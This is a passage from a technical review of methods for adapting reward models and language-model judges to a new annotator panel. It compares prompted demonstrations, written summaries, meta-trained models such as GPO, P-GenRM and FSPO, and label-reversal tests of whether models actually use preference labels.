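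Thonet and colleagues blame the format, arguing that language models learn to write natural text, not to pick an option by number. Their experiments on writing answers fit this explanation. When the same Llama model read the examples, described the user and then wrote an answer, a language-model judge preferred it to the model's unprompted answer 75% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. Fine-tuning the model directly on the preferences with DPO, a standard method, also reached 75%. However, GPT-4o had written all the answers in the examples, so a 3-billion-weight model could improve by imitating them without learning anything about the particular user. Like the title-writing results of Rezk and colleagues, these results are about writing answers rather than predicting choices.

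### Judges and real annotators

Ryan and colleagues provide the best evidence from human users. They ran Llama judges on the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, with demonstrations from the user whose choices the judge had to predict. They tried ten candidate sets of demonstrations per user. For each set, the judge first predicted the user's choices and explained its predictions, and they kept only the comparisons it predicted correctly, with the explanations.

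| | No examples | Selected demonstrations | Written summary only | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 3B | 54.2% | 53.2% | 50.9% | 69.0% |
| Arena, 8B | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Arena, 70B | 56.7% | 62.0% | 53.7% | 71.5% |
| PRISM, 3B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.8% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 64.3% |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.4% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 63.5% |

Demonstrations raised the largest judge's score by 3.4 points on PRISM, well outside the margin of error of about 1.2 points on each figure. Its 5.3-point gain on Arena is less certain because the margins there are about 4 points. The smallest judge gained nothing. A handful of a real person's choices can therefore improve an unmodified model's predictions, at least if the model is large enough.

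The fine-tuned reward models did better still, although they were not personalised. In the 70B rows, demonstrations improved on the plain judge by a little over a third as much as fine-tuning did. But the fine-tuned models learned from far more labels, so the figures mainly show that learning what chat users generally prefer helped more than seeing a few of the particular user's choices. This favours fine-tuning for a nurses' panel if the nurses can supply thousands of labels. Ryan and colleagues did not test a judge with other users' choices in its prompt, which would be closest to pasting in a panel's labels.

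The procedure for selecting demonstrations may have limited the judges' performance. Suppose a judge prefers long answers and a nurse prefers short ones. The procedure discards the comparisons the judge gets wrong, which are the ones that reveal this difference. The remaining comparisons mostly show the nurse and the judge agreeing. Repeated tries with random subsets may not fix this, since each try applies the same filter.

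The PRISM data also limits what we can conclude about the nurses from these results. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's 1,500 original participants came from 75 countries, and the models they rated had instructions to keep answers under 50 words. This limit was meant to stop length from influencing the ratings, but it also means they could hardly reflect a preference for brevity.

Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on seven judges from other model families, with both demonstrations and a written summary in the prompt. All seven improved on PRISM, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. On Arena, five improved by up to 3.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.5 and 1.8 points. The Gemini and GPT figures come from single runs, so the two losses may be noise. Without any examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro already agreed with 68.1% of the Arena choices, close to the fine-tuned Llama models. Ryan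 and colleagues point out that its developers may have tuned it on the public Arena data.

PRISM is probably the fairer test for that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 57.8% there, still about 4 points below the weakest fine-tuned reward model. Larger Llama judges benefited more from demonstrations, but in the other families a more capable judge did not always gain more. GPT-4o-mini, for example, improved more on PRISM than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so these results do not establish how well a frontier judge of late 2026 would use a nurse's examples. A developer with access to one can easily test this by comparing its agreement on held-out labels with and without the demonstrations.

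### Summaries and retrieved examples

A written summary should help if the model has difficulty working out what the examples have in common. A summary such as "Prefers two-sentence answers that refer the caller to a pharmacist" is shorter and easier to apply than thirty blocks of text, and a nurse can read and correct it.

A few choices are consistent with many summaries of a user. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* shows that language models can describe a user who would prefer the chosen answer and, just as convincingly, one who would prefer the rejected answer. If a nurse picks the shorter ibuprofen answer, she may like brevity, or caution, or being sent to a pharmacist. To address this, Ryan and colleagues test the model's explanations on some of the user's other labels before the model writes the summary, but most of their users had few labels to test on.

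Their summaries were not very specific. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an assistant, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each summary strongly matched its user's statement. For the 70B model, 56% of summaries matched, compared with about 46% when they paired each summary with a random user. The most common themes among the Arena summaries were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity about learning, which hardly distinguish one user from another. This makes it unsurprising that the summary alone did not help the 70B judge.

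The 8B judge did benefit when Ryan and colleagues gave it better summary-writing instructions, which they had optimised with the 70B model. With both a summary and demonstrations, it reached 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM, compared with 53.7% and 52.8% for the plain judge. The Arena gain of nearly 8 points is the largest in their tests of prompted judges. The summary alone produced most of that gain, bringing the judge to 59.2%, so how the model writes the summary matters a good deal.

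*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit with a small model, Zephyr-7B. Its annotators were 50 famous people simulated by GPT-4, which chose the answer each person would prefer. Human checkers agreed with 78% of its choices. Zephyr read a few questions with the answers a person preferred, then wrote two paragraphs about that person's background and preferences. These examples were not full demonstrations because they left out the rejected answers, though adding those had not helped in early trials. Tang and colleagues compared the paragraphs with a reference description that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name. The word overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than the 0.22 overlap with a random other person's reference. When GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs from the same kind of examples, the overlap was 0.29 with the right person's reference and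 0.26 with a random other person's.

Neither the examples nor the summaries changed Zephyr's predictions much for the ten people tested. Both slightly improved results on questions where people with opposing views want different answers, such as those about politics, but worsened them on the questions particular to each person. Even the reference description brought only a modest improvement, so the problem was partly poor summaries and partly Zephyr's failure to make full use of a good one. Separate adapters, each fine-tuned on 100 of one person's comparisons, did much better. However, Tang and colleagues measured which answer Zephyr was more likely to write, and a model that judges the two answers side by side might respond differently to the same description.

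The evidence for retrieval is weaker. Tang and colleagues found that adding more examples to Zephyr's prompt did not reliably improve its predictions, and that retrieved examples did not reliably help four other models either. In the writing experiments of Thonet and colleagues, answers based on a few retrieved examples beat the unprompted model's 66% of the time, compared with 70% when the prompt contained the whole training set. This is possibly because people's tastes in style do not depend much on the topic. A nurse's choice on a question about sunburn may show her preference for short answers better than her choice on another question about ibuprofen. Retrieval also changes the examples for every judgement, so a server can no longer process them once and reuse the results.

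### When either answer can be right

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* uses synthetic preferences under which any of the candidate answers can be the preferred one, so a judge cannot do well by picking what most people like. Suppose a judge compares the two ibuprofen answers twice, once after seeing the choices of someone who likes detail and once after seeing the choices of someone who likes brevity. A judge that picks the same answer regardless of the history will be right only once.

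General language models struggled on this test, both as judges and as writers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning is "almost necessary" for models to use the feedback in their input, and reports that fine-tuned models with only 7 to 8 billion weights did better than unmodified ones. This fine-tuning was meta-training rather than training on the nurses' own labels.

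## Reward models trained in advance to learn from demonstrations

General language models get little training in predicting one person's choices from that person's earlier ones. In meta-training, the developer gathers labelled comparisons from many groups or users and trains a model to predict some of each group's or user's choices from a few of the others. The model can then use labels from a new group or user as demonstrations, without any change to its weights.

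### One training step

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues, shows the procedure in its simplest form. Suppose the company already has labels from forty earlier panels, including pharmacists, teachers and parents of young children. One step of training then runs as follows:

1. Pick a panel at random, say the pharmacists, who labelled 200 comparisons.
2. Pick a number m at random, say 30, and split the 200 comparisons at random into 30 context examples, which keep their labels, and 170 targets, whose labels the model does not receive.
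3. Have the model predict the labels of the 170 targets from the 30 context examples.
4. Change the model's weights slightly, so that the true labels become more probable.

The next step picks another panel and another split. The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −average of [ log p(y_i | x_i, context), summed over the targets i = m+1, …, n ],

where x_i is a target, y_i is its true label, n is the number of comparisons the panel has labelled, and the average runs over panels and splits. For a choice between two answers, p is the sigmoid of the score gap, so each term is the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains an ordinary reward model. The only change is that the gap now depends on the context examples as well as on the two answers.

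All forty panels share one set of weights. If pharmacists like detail and parents like brevity, weights that always favour long answers will lower the loss on one panel and raise it on the other. To do well on both, the model has to infer the kind of panel from the context. Learning what every panel likes can also lower the loss, and is useful, but it doesn't require demonstrations. Because m varies from step to step (Zhao and colleagues drew it from between 10 and 100), the model is trained on both short and long lists of examples.

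GPO uses a frozen language model to turn each question and answer into one vector. A small, separate transformer with six layers takes these vectors as input and makes the predictions, and step 4 changes only this transformer. Thirty demonstrations therefore take up thirty positions in the input, compared with 18,000 tokens if the developer pasted in the full texts. However, the transformer can't use any information that the vectors leave out. Averaging the language model's internal vectors over all the tokens gave better predictions than taking the vector at the last token, which standard reward models use to compute their score.

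### Why the order of the examples should not matter

Thirty labelled comparisons carry the same information in any order, but an ordinary transformer can give a different prediction when they are shuffled. It adds a position code to each item in its input, because word order matters in text. With limited training data, the model may pick up accidental patterns in these codes and, for instance, give the last example extra weight.

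GPO drops the position codes. Without them, the transformer could no longer tell which label belongs to which answer, so Zhao and colleagues join each answer's vector and its label into a single item. Targets have a zero in place of the label. Context examples can draw only on one another, while a target can draw on the context but not on other targets. Shuffling the context therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, and the model can predict any number of targets in one pass without the predictions affecting each other.

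The GPO paper compares this design with a standard transformer that keeps the position codes and reads its input from left to right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the group, GPO scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The two models differed in both position codes and attention restrictions, so the comparison does not show how much order alone matters.

Judges that read demonstrations as text need position codes to read the answers, so they can't drop the codes. Training on a fresh random selection of each user's examples every time should reduce the effect of demonstration order, but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

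### Twenty-two US groups and fourteen countries

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys with language models from 2023, and these results cover only that setting. Each "answer" was an option in a multiple-choice question, labeled with the share of the group that chose it. The US data had 500 questions and 22 groups, such as women, Hindus and people earning over $100,000. The international data had 2,554 questions and 14 countries. GPO trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups. It then received 15 example questions from each remaining group when the vectors came from Alpaca-7B, or 20 when they came from Llama-2-13B.

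The score measures how closely the predicted shares match the real ones. For the US questions, where the options form a scale, it is

score = 1 − (average distance the answers would have to move along the scale) / (number of options − 1).

Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model predicts 25% for each. To match the prediction, the answers would have to move half a step on average, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model with no information about the group can therefore score well above zero, and differences of a few hundredths matter.

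With 15 or 20 examples per group, GPO did best on the US data, 7.1% ahead of a language model that Zhao and colleagues had meta-trained to read the examples as text. Fine-tuning the language model separately for each group did worse than both but better than any prompting method. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. Putting the examples in the prompt of the unmodified language model did worst, scoring even lower than the same model without examples. On the international data, GPO led the second-best method by 8.4%. The meta-trained language model came second there with Llama and third with Alpaca, and it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

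The 7.1% is therefore the gap between two meta-trained models. GPO had a larger lead over per-group fine-tuning on the US data, but it had already trained on up to four-fifths of the other groups. The fine-tuned models started from a general language model and had only 15 or 20 questions to learn from. Zhao and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model with the same prior training as GPO, so this lead is not direct evidence that demonstrations can replace fine-tuning.

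The test groups also overlapped with the training groups. Every woman in the survey belongs to a region, an income band and perhaps a party, so when "women" is a test group, the training groups already include many of its members. Zhao and colleagues describe splitting the groups but not the questions, so GPO had probably trained on how Democrats and Southerners answered a question before it predicted women's answers to the same one. A company adapting a reward model to nurses would not have other groups' judgments of a new pair of answers.

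Each of the 15 examples summarizes many labels, because it gives the share of a whole group that chose each answer. Measuring a share to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 respondents, so 15 questions would need nearly 5,800 individual answers from nurses. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individual survey participants, using 12 of each person's own answers as the context. GPO again did best across 15 survey topics, but they compared it with per-person fine-tuning on only one topic, because training a model for each of about a thousand people would have taken too much computing time.

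In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a description of the group to the examples, and the score fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The small transformer has no general knowledge for interpreting a description of an unfamiliar group, so a company could not help it by specifying that the new annotators are nurses. A language model that reads text might benefit from this information.

### From survey shares to choices between chat answers

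Zhao and colleagues described a version of GPO for pairwise comparisons but did not test it. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested it on the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, in which real people chose between or rated chat answers. The table shows agreement with new users for methods built on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

| | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified judge, no examples | 56.4% | 52.0% |
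| Unmodified judge, user's earlier choices in the prompt | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned on other users | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation per comparison | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 evaluations per comparison | 75.9% | 68.1% |

GPO did about as well as a prompted judge and 6 to 9 points worse than a pooled reward model with no information about the individual user, probably because GPO's language model stays frozen. To judge chat answers, a model first has to learn what most people like, and fine-tuning a whole language model teaches that much better than training a small transformer on averaged vectors. There was less of this to learn in the surveys because no option is better written than another.

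P-GenRM is a generative judge, and training it changes the language model. Its input contains three of the user's earlier choices. Before scoring, the judge writes a short description of the user, a list of weighted criteria (for instance, 30 for helpfulness and 5 for tone), and an assessment of both answers against those criteria. The criteria depend on the question, so the same user can get one list for music recommendations and another for moral philosophy.

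Training has three stages. First, the model imitates evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote, after a filtering step to keep the good ones. Next comes reinforcement learning with

reward = 0.5 × (coverage of the user's stated preferences) + 1.0 × (1 if the chosen answer scored higher, otherwise 0).

At this stage, the input omits the user's stated preferences, so the model has to infer them from the three choices. Another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the model's criteria cover the stated preferences, and the model gets credit for matches. In the last stage, the share of difficult comparisons gradually rises and only the final verdict earns credit. With imitation alone, the model scored 66.8% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, so most of the fully trained model's advantage over a prompted judge on PRISM came from the later stages.

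The finished model beat the pooled reward model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, each a gain of about two standard errors. This is the best evidence so far that a meta-trained judge can predict real people's choices better than a pooled model. Some of the gain may come from the finished model writing out its reasons, since the pooled model outputs only a number. But another result in the paper shows that the user's own choices also contribute.

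That result uses what the paper calls user prototypes. The developers cluster the inferred descriptions of users into 50 types. For a new user, the judge can repeat its evaluation with the choices of similar users from the same cluster in its input, and add the average of those scores to the average from the user's own choices. Sixteen evaluations based on the user's own choices plus eight based on similar users' choices gave the figures in the last row of the table. When the judge relied only on the eight similar users, agreement dropped to 66.9% on Arena, no better than the pooled reward model, and to 57.7% on PRISM, well below it. Other people's choices helped when added to the user's own but were a poor replacement for them. This is a mild warning for a panel, since most demonstrations would come from nurses other than the one whose choice the judge has to predict.

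Meta-training also mattered less when the judge was already strong. Unmodified o3, prompted to write a description and weighted criteria in the same way, reached 69.1% on Arena and 63.9% on PRISM. The meta-trained 8-billion-parameter judge scored 3.5 and 1.5 points higher, but neither lead is clearly larger than chance. On PRISM, o3's prompt may have included more than demonstrations, because it has a place for the user's stated requirements, which PRISM participants had written down. Using o3 avoids meta-training, but it took about six times as long to judge the Arena test set.

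All these new users came from the same two sources as the training users. The paper also tests P-GenRM on different data, LaMP-QA, which contains questions from an online forum and what each asker wanted from the answer. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, two of them from the same six, scored how well the answers met the askers' wishes. Each judge being tested then read three of the user's earlier interactions and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of the six models. The average rank correlation was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger unmodified model. With six models to rank, swapping two neighbours in one of the three subject areas changes that area's correlation by 0.057 and the average by 0.019. P-GenRM's lead is equal to one such swap, which is far too little to support the paper's claim of strong generalisation.

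### Training on simulated users

Few companies have labels from hundreds of groups. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained on simulated users and then tested the result on real people. Their model, a 3-billion-weight Llama, reads four or eight of a user's labelled comparisons as text. Training follows the same loop as GPO, with a user in place of a group and a different loss. An answer's score is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become under the trained model than under the model it started from. The loss is

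loss = (score gap between chosen and rejected answer − 1/(2β))²,

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, and training pulls the gap down as well as up to reach it. Since the score is based on the model's own probabilities, the same model can judge answers and write them.

Singh and colleagues argue that simulated users must be both varied and consistent. If a language model answers the same question ten times, its answers are nearly identical, so a preference between them provides little information. They had the model first list different points of view, then write one answer for each. With this method and several language models, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.94 to 0.71.

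Consistency was harder to achieve, because a description such as "a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys festivals" does not settle whether she would prefer a vegan recipe or a steakhouse. A language model labelling on her behalf might answer differently each time, leaving no stable preference for a meta-trained model to learn to infer. So whenever a description left a choice open, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. Repeated labels for the same comparison went from being about as unpredictable as a 66–34 split to about as unpredictable as a 97–3 split. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed with each other too much, because a model can only transfer what it learns from one user to another if their tastes overlap.

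On a set of 1,500 simulated users, GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the starting model, given the user's description.

| | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training, no information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Unmodified model given the true description | 90.9% |

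About two-thirds of FSPO's improvement over 50% thus required no information about the user. The description step, in which the model learns to summarise the user's choices in words before answering, added nearly 8 points more. Training favours summaries that are closer to the true description. This works well with simulated users because a true description exists. For a real panel, nobody has a correct summary to train against, although a company could ask the annotators to write one.

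In the human study, 50 people recruited online each labelled nine comparisons and then chose between pairs of answers to eleven other questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the starting model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned to write the dataset's answers 72.3% of the time. Training on simulated users therefore carried over to real ones, at least for recommendation questions such as how to spend a weekend. But the participants never saw answers from the pooled model, which had beaten the starting model 72.4% of the time in the simulation, so it is unclear how much of the preference for FSPO came from the nine labels. The study also tested how well FSPO writes answers rather than how well it predicts people's choices.

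Singh and colleagues do report held-out agreement on PRISM, where FSPO reached 82.8% and pooled training 61.7%. If this is right, it is by a wide margin the largest gain from demonstrations on real people's choices, but there are reasons to doubt it. The pooled figure is close to the 63.3% in *P-GenRM*, so the two test sets seem about equally hard for a pooled model, yet P-GenRM gained only 2 to 5 points from personalisation while FSPO gained 21. PRISM participants rated several answers to the same message, so comparisons from one message may have appeared in both the prompt and the test. The brief description of the experiment doesn't rule this out, and it omits the number of demonstrations and the margin of error. The 82.8% is weak evidence until somebody repeats the experiment with all comparisons from each message kept together in either the prompt or the test.

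### Recognising an author's style

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, meta-trained a judge for a narrower task. Given a text by one author and two candidate texts, the judge has to pick the candidate closer to the author's style. The example text has no rejected alternative, so it is not a demonstration in the sense of a labelled comparison. No author chose between the candidates either, because Li and colleagues built the pairs. The "preferred" text was another piece by the same author or a copy of the example with up to six words swapped for synonyms. The other text came from a different author or a language model.

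The judge was trained on 63 authors, and the main test used five new ones. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 77% to 94%, while standard scalar reward models scored between 65% and 70%. The trained model also scored 92% on blogs, interviews and chat logs, kinds of writing it had not been trained on. However, a lightly edited copy of a text in the input is easy to spot, and five authors are too few to show how well the judge would do on authors in general. An unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama also scored 94%, on all three test sets.

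Together with the o3 results, this suggests that meta-training often gives a small model a skill that larger models already have to some degree. Meta-training is still valuable in RLHF because a small reward model is much cheaper to run, but a company with access to a strong judge should test that judge first.

### What the earlier groups must have in common with the new one

A meta-trained model can adapt to the nurses from demonstrations without another training run, but only after it has been fine-tuned on many earlier groups. That earlier training takes a modest amount of computing (each of Singh and colleagues' runs used eight graphics processors for eight hours), but the labels are expensive. Meta-training is reasonable when the company expects new panels every month, or when it already has a large set of comparisons and a record of who made each one. Gathering preferences from forty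 panels to avoid one fine-tuning run makes no sense.

None of these experiments meets the replacement criterion. They show that meta-trained models can beat a general model fine-tuned on a handful of labels, and that the best can beat a pooled model that isn't adapted to the new annotators. None compares a meta-trained model with one trained on the same earlier groups and then fine-tuned on the new group's labels.

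The most important condition is that the new population resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the earlier panels were of two types, half choosing the longer answer 75% of the time and half choosing it 30% of the time. The nurses pick the shorter answer in all three of their demonstrations. A panel of the first type would do this with probability 0.25³ = 1.6%, and one of the second type with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%. A perfectly meta-trained model would therefore assign a 96% probability to the nurses being of the second type, and would predict that they choose the longer answer 0.96 × 30% + 0.04 × 75% = 32% of the time. Three labels alone could not support such a precise estimate, which depends on what the model learned from the earlier panels.

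Now suppose the nurses choose the longer answer only 5% of the time. With more demonstrations, the model assigns a higher probability to the nurses being of the second type, and its prediction settles at 30% because no earlier panel chose the longer answer less often. A model fine-tuned on the nurses' labels would keep moving towards 5% as labels came in. Real networks only approximate this calculation and may extrapolate a little, but their training does not reward doing so correctly.

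Adaptation is more likely to work for a new population whose preferences lie between those of earlier ones. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran a toy simulation without a language model in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*. Their transformer, trained on three invented groups, also adapted to a user who mixed the groups' preferences. Training on more groups should cover more of these intermediate preferences. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of US groups used for training from 40% to 80%, GPO's score on the remaining groups rose from 0.920 to 0.946.

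The nurses' labels should also resemble the examples the model trained on. P-GenRM learned from three choices by one person, which is a different kind of input from thirty choices by thirty people. A model trained on individuals has learned to infer one consistent taste from the labels, and a panel may not have one. GPO's survey groups are closer to a panel because each example combines many people's answers.

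Finally, the earlier groups must disagree often enough. If they agree on 95% of the training comparisons, a model can get nearly all of them right by learning only the common preference and ignoring the demonstrations, so training does little to teach it to use the demonstrations' labels. If the groups disagree on everything, as in some simulated datasets, the model gets plenty of practice using those labels but learns to predict much sharper divisions than those between nurses and crowdworkers. A company can measure disagreement before training by having several of its earlier panels label the same few hundred comparisons and counting how often their majorities differ.

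## Whether the model uses the labels or only the texts

In thirty demonstrations from the nurses, the texts show what callers ask and what the answers look like, and the labels show which answers the nurses picked. In-context adaptation depends on the labels. Suppose a panel of patients who like long explanations judges the same thirty comparisons and picks the opposite answer every time. The two sets of demonstrations then differ only in their labels, so a model that uses only the texts will predict the same choices for both panels.

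A model that uses only the texts can still appear to have adapted. Thirty health questions in the input may lead it to favour cautious answers, which the nurses happen to prefer. Even the best results with real people don't rule this out. P-GenRM predicted users' choices less well when it was given only similar users' histories, but a history contains a user's questions as well as their choices, and the lack of either could explain the drop.

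### Reversing the labels

A developer can test whether the model uses the labels or only the texts by reversing the labels in the demonstrations, keeping the texts the same, and seeing which predictions change. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change.

A high flip rate isn't always right. Suppose, for simplicity, that the demonstrations add some amount to the model's score gap without them, and that reversing the labels reverses the sign of this amount. In the ibuprofen example, the initial gap is +1.0 and the nurses' demonstrations lower it by 1.5. In a second comparison, answer A is slightly longer than answer B, but B recommends a dangerous dose.

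| | No demonstrations | Nurses' labels | Reversed labels | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | +1.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 | Yes |
| Dangerous dose in B | +3.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 | No |

The prediction changes only if the demonstrations' effect is larger than the initial gap. A correct learner should change its ibuprofen prediction, because people with the opposite taste would pick the longer answer. It should keep the other prediction, because even people who like short answers don't want a dangerous dose. The correct flip rate is 100% on contested comparisons and 0% on uncontested ones. If 30 of 100 test comparisons are contested, the correct overall flip rate is 30%. A measured rate of 14% is then about half the correct rate, whereas it would be about a seventh if every comparison were contested.

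Reversing the labels is also a problem for demonstrations that nurses agree on. If one of the thirty demonstrations includes a dangerous dose, reversing its label implies a nurse who prefers dangerous doses. No such nurse exists, so it is unclear what a correct learner should predict she would prefer.

### A flip rate of 14%

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, avoided both problems by testing on simulated users whose rules they knew. They reversed the labels in selected demonstrations and kept a reversed set only if at least one user could have given the new labels and every such user would choose the other answer in the test comparison. A perfect learner would therefore have a flip rate of 100%, and uncontested comparisons can't explain a low rate.

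Wang and colleagues tested two small reward models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, which they had trained to predict a user's choices from four demonstrations on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. When the labels were changed to describe a user who would choose the other answer, the prediction flipped in an average of 14.05% of cases and stayed the same in the other 86%. Qwen's flip rate was 6.8% on UF-P-2 and 20.8% on UF-P-4.

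On UF-P-2, the flip rate also limits held-out agreement. The two types of user disagree on every comparison, so reversing all the labels turns one type's history into the other's. Suppose the types are equally common and the model predicts each test comparison twice, once with each history. If it gives the same answer both times, it is right exactly once. If its answers differ, it is right twice or wrong twice. Let a be the agreement and f the flip rate. The model is then right both times on a share af of the comparisons, and gives the same answer both times on a share 2a(1 − f). These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so

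a ≤ 1 / (2 − f).

With a flip rate of 6.8%, agreement cannot exceed 51.8%. Qwen's agreement averaged 53.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which is consistent with that limit. Reaching 75% agreement would require a flip rate of at least 67%.

### Near-perfect training accuracy

The models might have a low flip rate because they ignore the demonstrations altogether. To check, Wang and colleagues measured training accuracy (agreement on the comparisons used for training) with and without demonstrations. The table shows their results for UF-P-2.

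| | Training comparisons, no demonstrations | Training comparisons, with demonstrations | New comparisons, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | 48.4% | 97.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama, 1B | 49.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |

The models clearly used the demonstrations in training, but what they learned barely helped with new comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in a user's history.

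The dataset's design makes such a shortcut easy. Each set of four demonstrations comes from a pool of 100 comparisons, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training cases, so almost every case has its own combination of demonstration texts. If a case keeps the same four demonstrations throughout training, a model can memorise which answer goes with that combination without using the labels. That would produce near-perfect accuracy in training and near-chance accuracy on new comparisons.

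But the gap between training and test accuracy does not prove this. A model could also use the labels to recognise the type of user, then memorise what each type chose in each training comparison, which would produce the same gap. Reversing the labels on the training comparisons would distinguish the two explanations, because predictions would change only if the model had used the labels. Wang and colleagues report flip rates only for evaluation comparisons. The two explanations call for different remedies. Drawing new demonstrations on every pass through the data makes combinations harder to memorise, whereas a model that memorises each type's choices needs more training comparisons.

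Wang and colleagues also tried explaining the labels by adding an instruction to Qwen's input, in both training and testing, to compare the chosen and rejected answers and infer what the user likes. On UF-P-2, the flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% and agreement from 53.3% to 54.0%. On UF-P-4, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 8.2% and agreement from 60.5% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be an intrinsic limitation of in-context learning, but they tested only one instruction on one very small model, which is weak evidence for that.

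### Larger models and other training methods

Even very small models can learn to use labels when the task is simple. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) simulated users, half of whom preferred to talk about dogs and half about cats. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with users' earlier choices in its input, predicted all the new choices correctly. Both kinds of user judged descriptions of the same animals, so the model could not have done this from the texts alone. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% for users choosing between rabbits and birds, so some of what it had learned was specific to cats and dogs.

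On UF-P-2, which was much harder, the same model reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for a model with no information about the user and 69.1% for a model told what the user valued. The demonstrations produced only about a seventh of the gain that came from stating the user's values. Two 3-billion-parameter models did no better, at 59.3% and 59.1%. Nam and colleagues report that even 7- and 8-billion-parameter models given demonstrations were less accurate than a 3-billion-parameter model given summaries from their method.

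That method trains a second model to summarise the user's history in words and rewards it when the summary helps the reward model predict the user's choices. With these summaries, the 0.5-billion-parameter reward model reached 69.4% on UF-P-2, as accurate as when it was told the user's true preference. This suggests that a language model can extract a preference from labelled text if its training rewards it for doing so. However, Wang and colleagues got only 51.8% when they ran the method with Qwen. The versions of UF-P-2 used for these two results cannot be equivalent, since a model with no user information scores 58% on one and 50% on the other.

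Results also conflict for Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL). It trains an encoder to turn a user's labelled comparisons into a vector, which the reward model receives as an extra input. With the small language model GPT-2, VPL reached 74.8% on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% without user information. When Poddar and colleagues flipped half of the labels in the users' histories, VPL did no better than the model without user information. The texts had not changed, so the gain must have come from the labels. But Nam and colleagues found that VPL barely improved on a model without user information at the same size, and Wang and colleagues measured about 50%. The same method gained 25 points in one study and little or nothing in the others, so the details of the training and data matter a great deal and may also have contributed to the 14% flip rate.

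*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) ran a reversal test on the VPL encoder, using simulated pet preferences. Reversing all the labels reversed the sign of the user's average vector with a 3-billion-parameter Llama but did not change the vector at all with an 8-billion-parameter one, so using a larger model did not make the encoder use the labels. VPL's training penalises vectors that stray from a fixed distribution, and a strong reward model can fit much of the data using only the prompt and answers, so the easiest solution can be to give every user the same vector. Demonstrations in text carry no such penalty, so the low flip rates reported by Wang and colleagues need at least a partly different explanation.

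Kim and Kim then trained the encoder to produce mirrored vectors for each user and an imaginary user who made the opposite choices. This raised agreement by about 5 points on UF-P-4 and about 1 on UF-P-2. A company could try something similar with text demonstrations by adding a copy of each contested training case with the labels reversed in both the demonstrations and the comparison to predict. Both versions would contain the same texts, so a model that memorised the texts would be right only half the time.

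### Earlier experiments on reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It mattered more that the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This makes sense if a model can already distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones and uses the demonstrations only to identify the task. But a judge that uses demonstrations only in this way learns nothing from them about a particular annotator's taste, which would fit the near-chance results of the chat models that Barreto and colleagues prompted.

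Later work found that larger models do follow reversed labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning, and the ability to follow reversed labels appeared as models got larger. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it.

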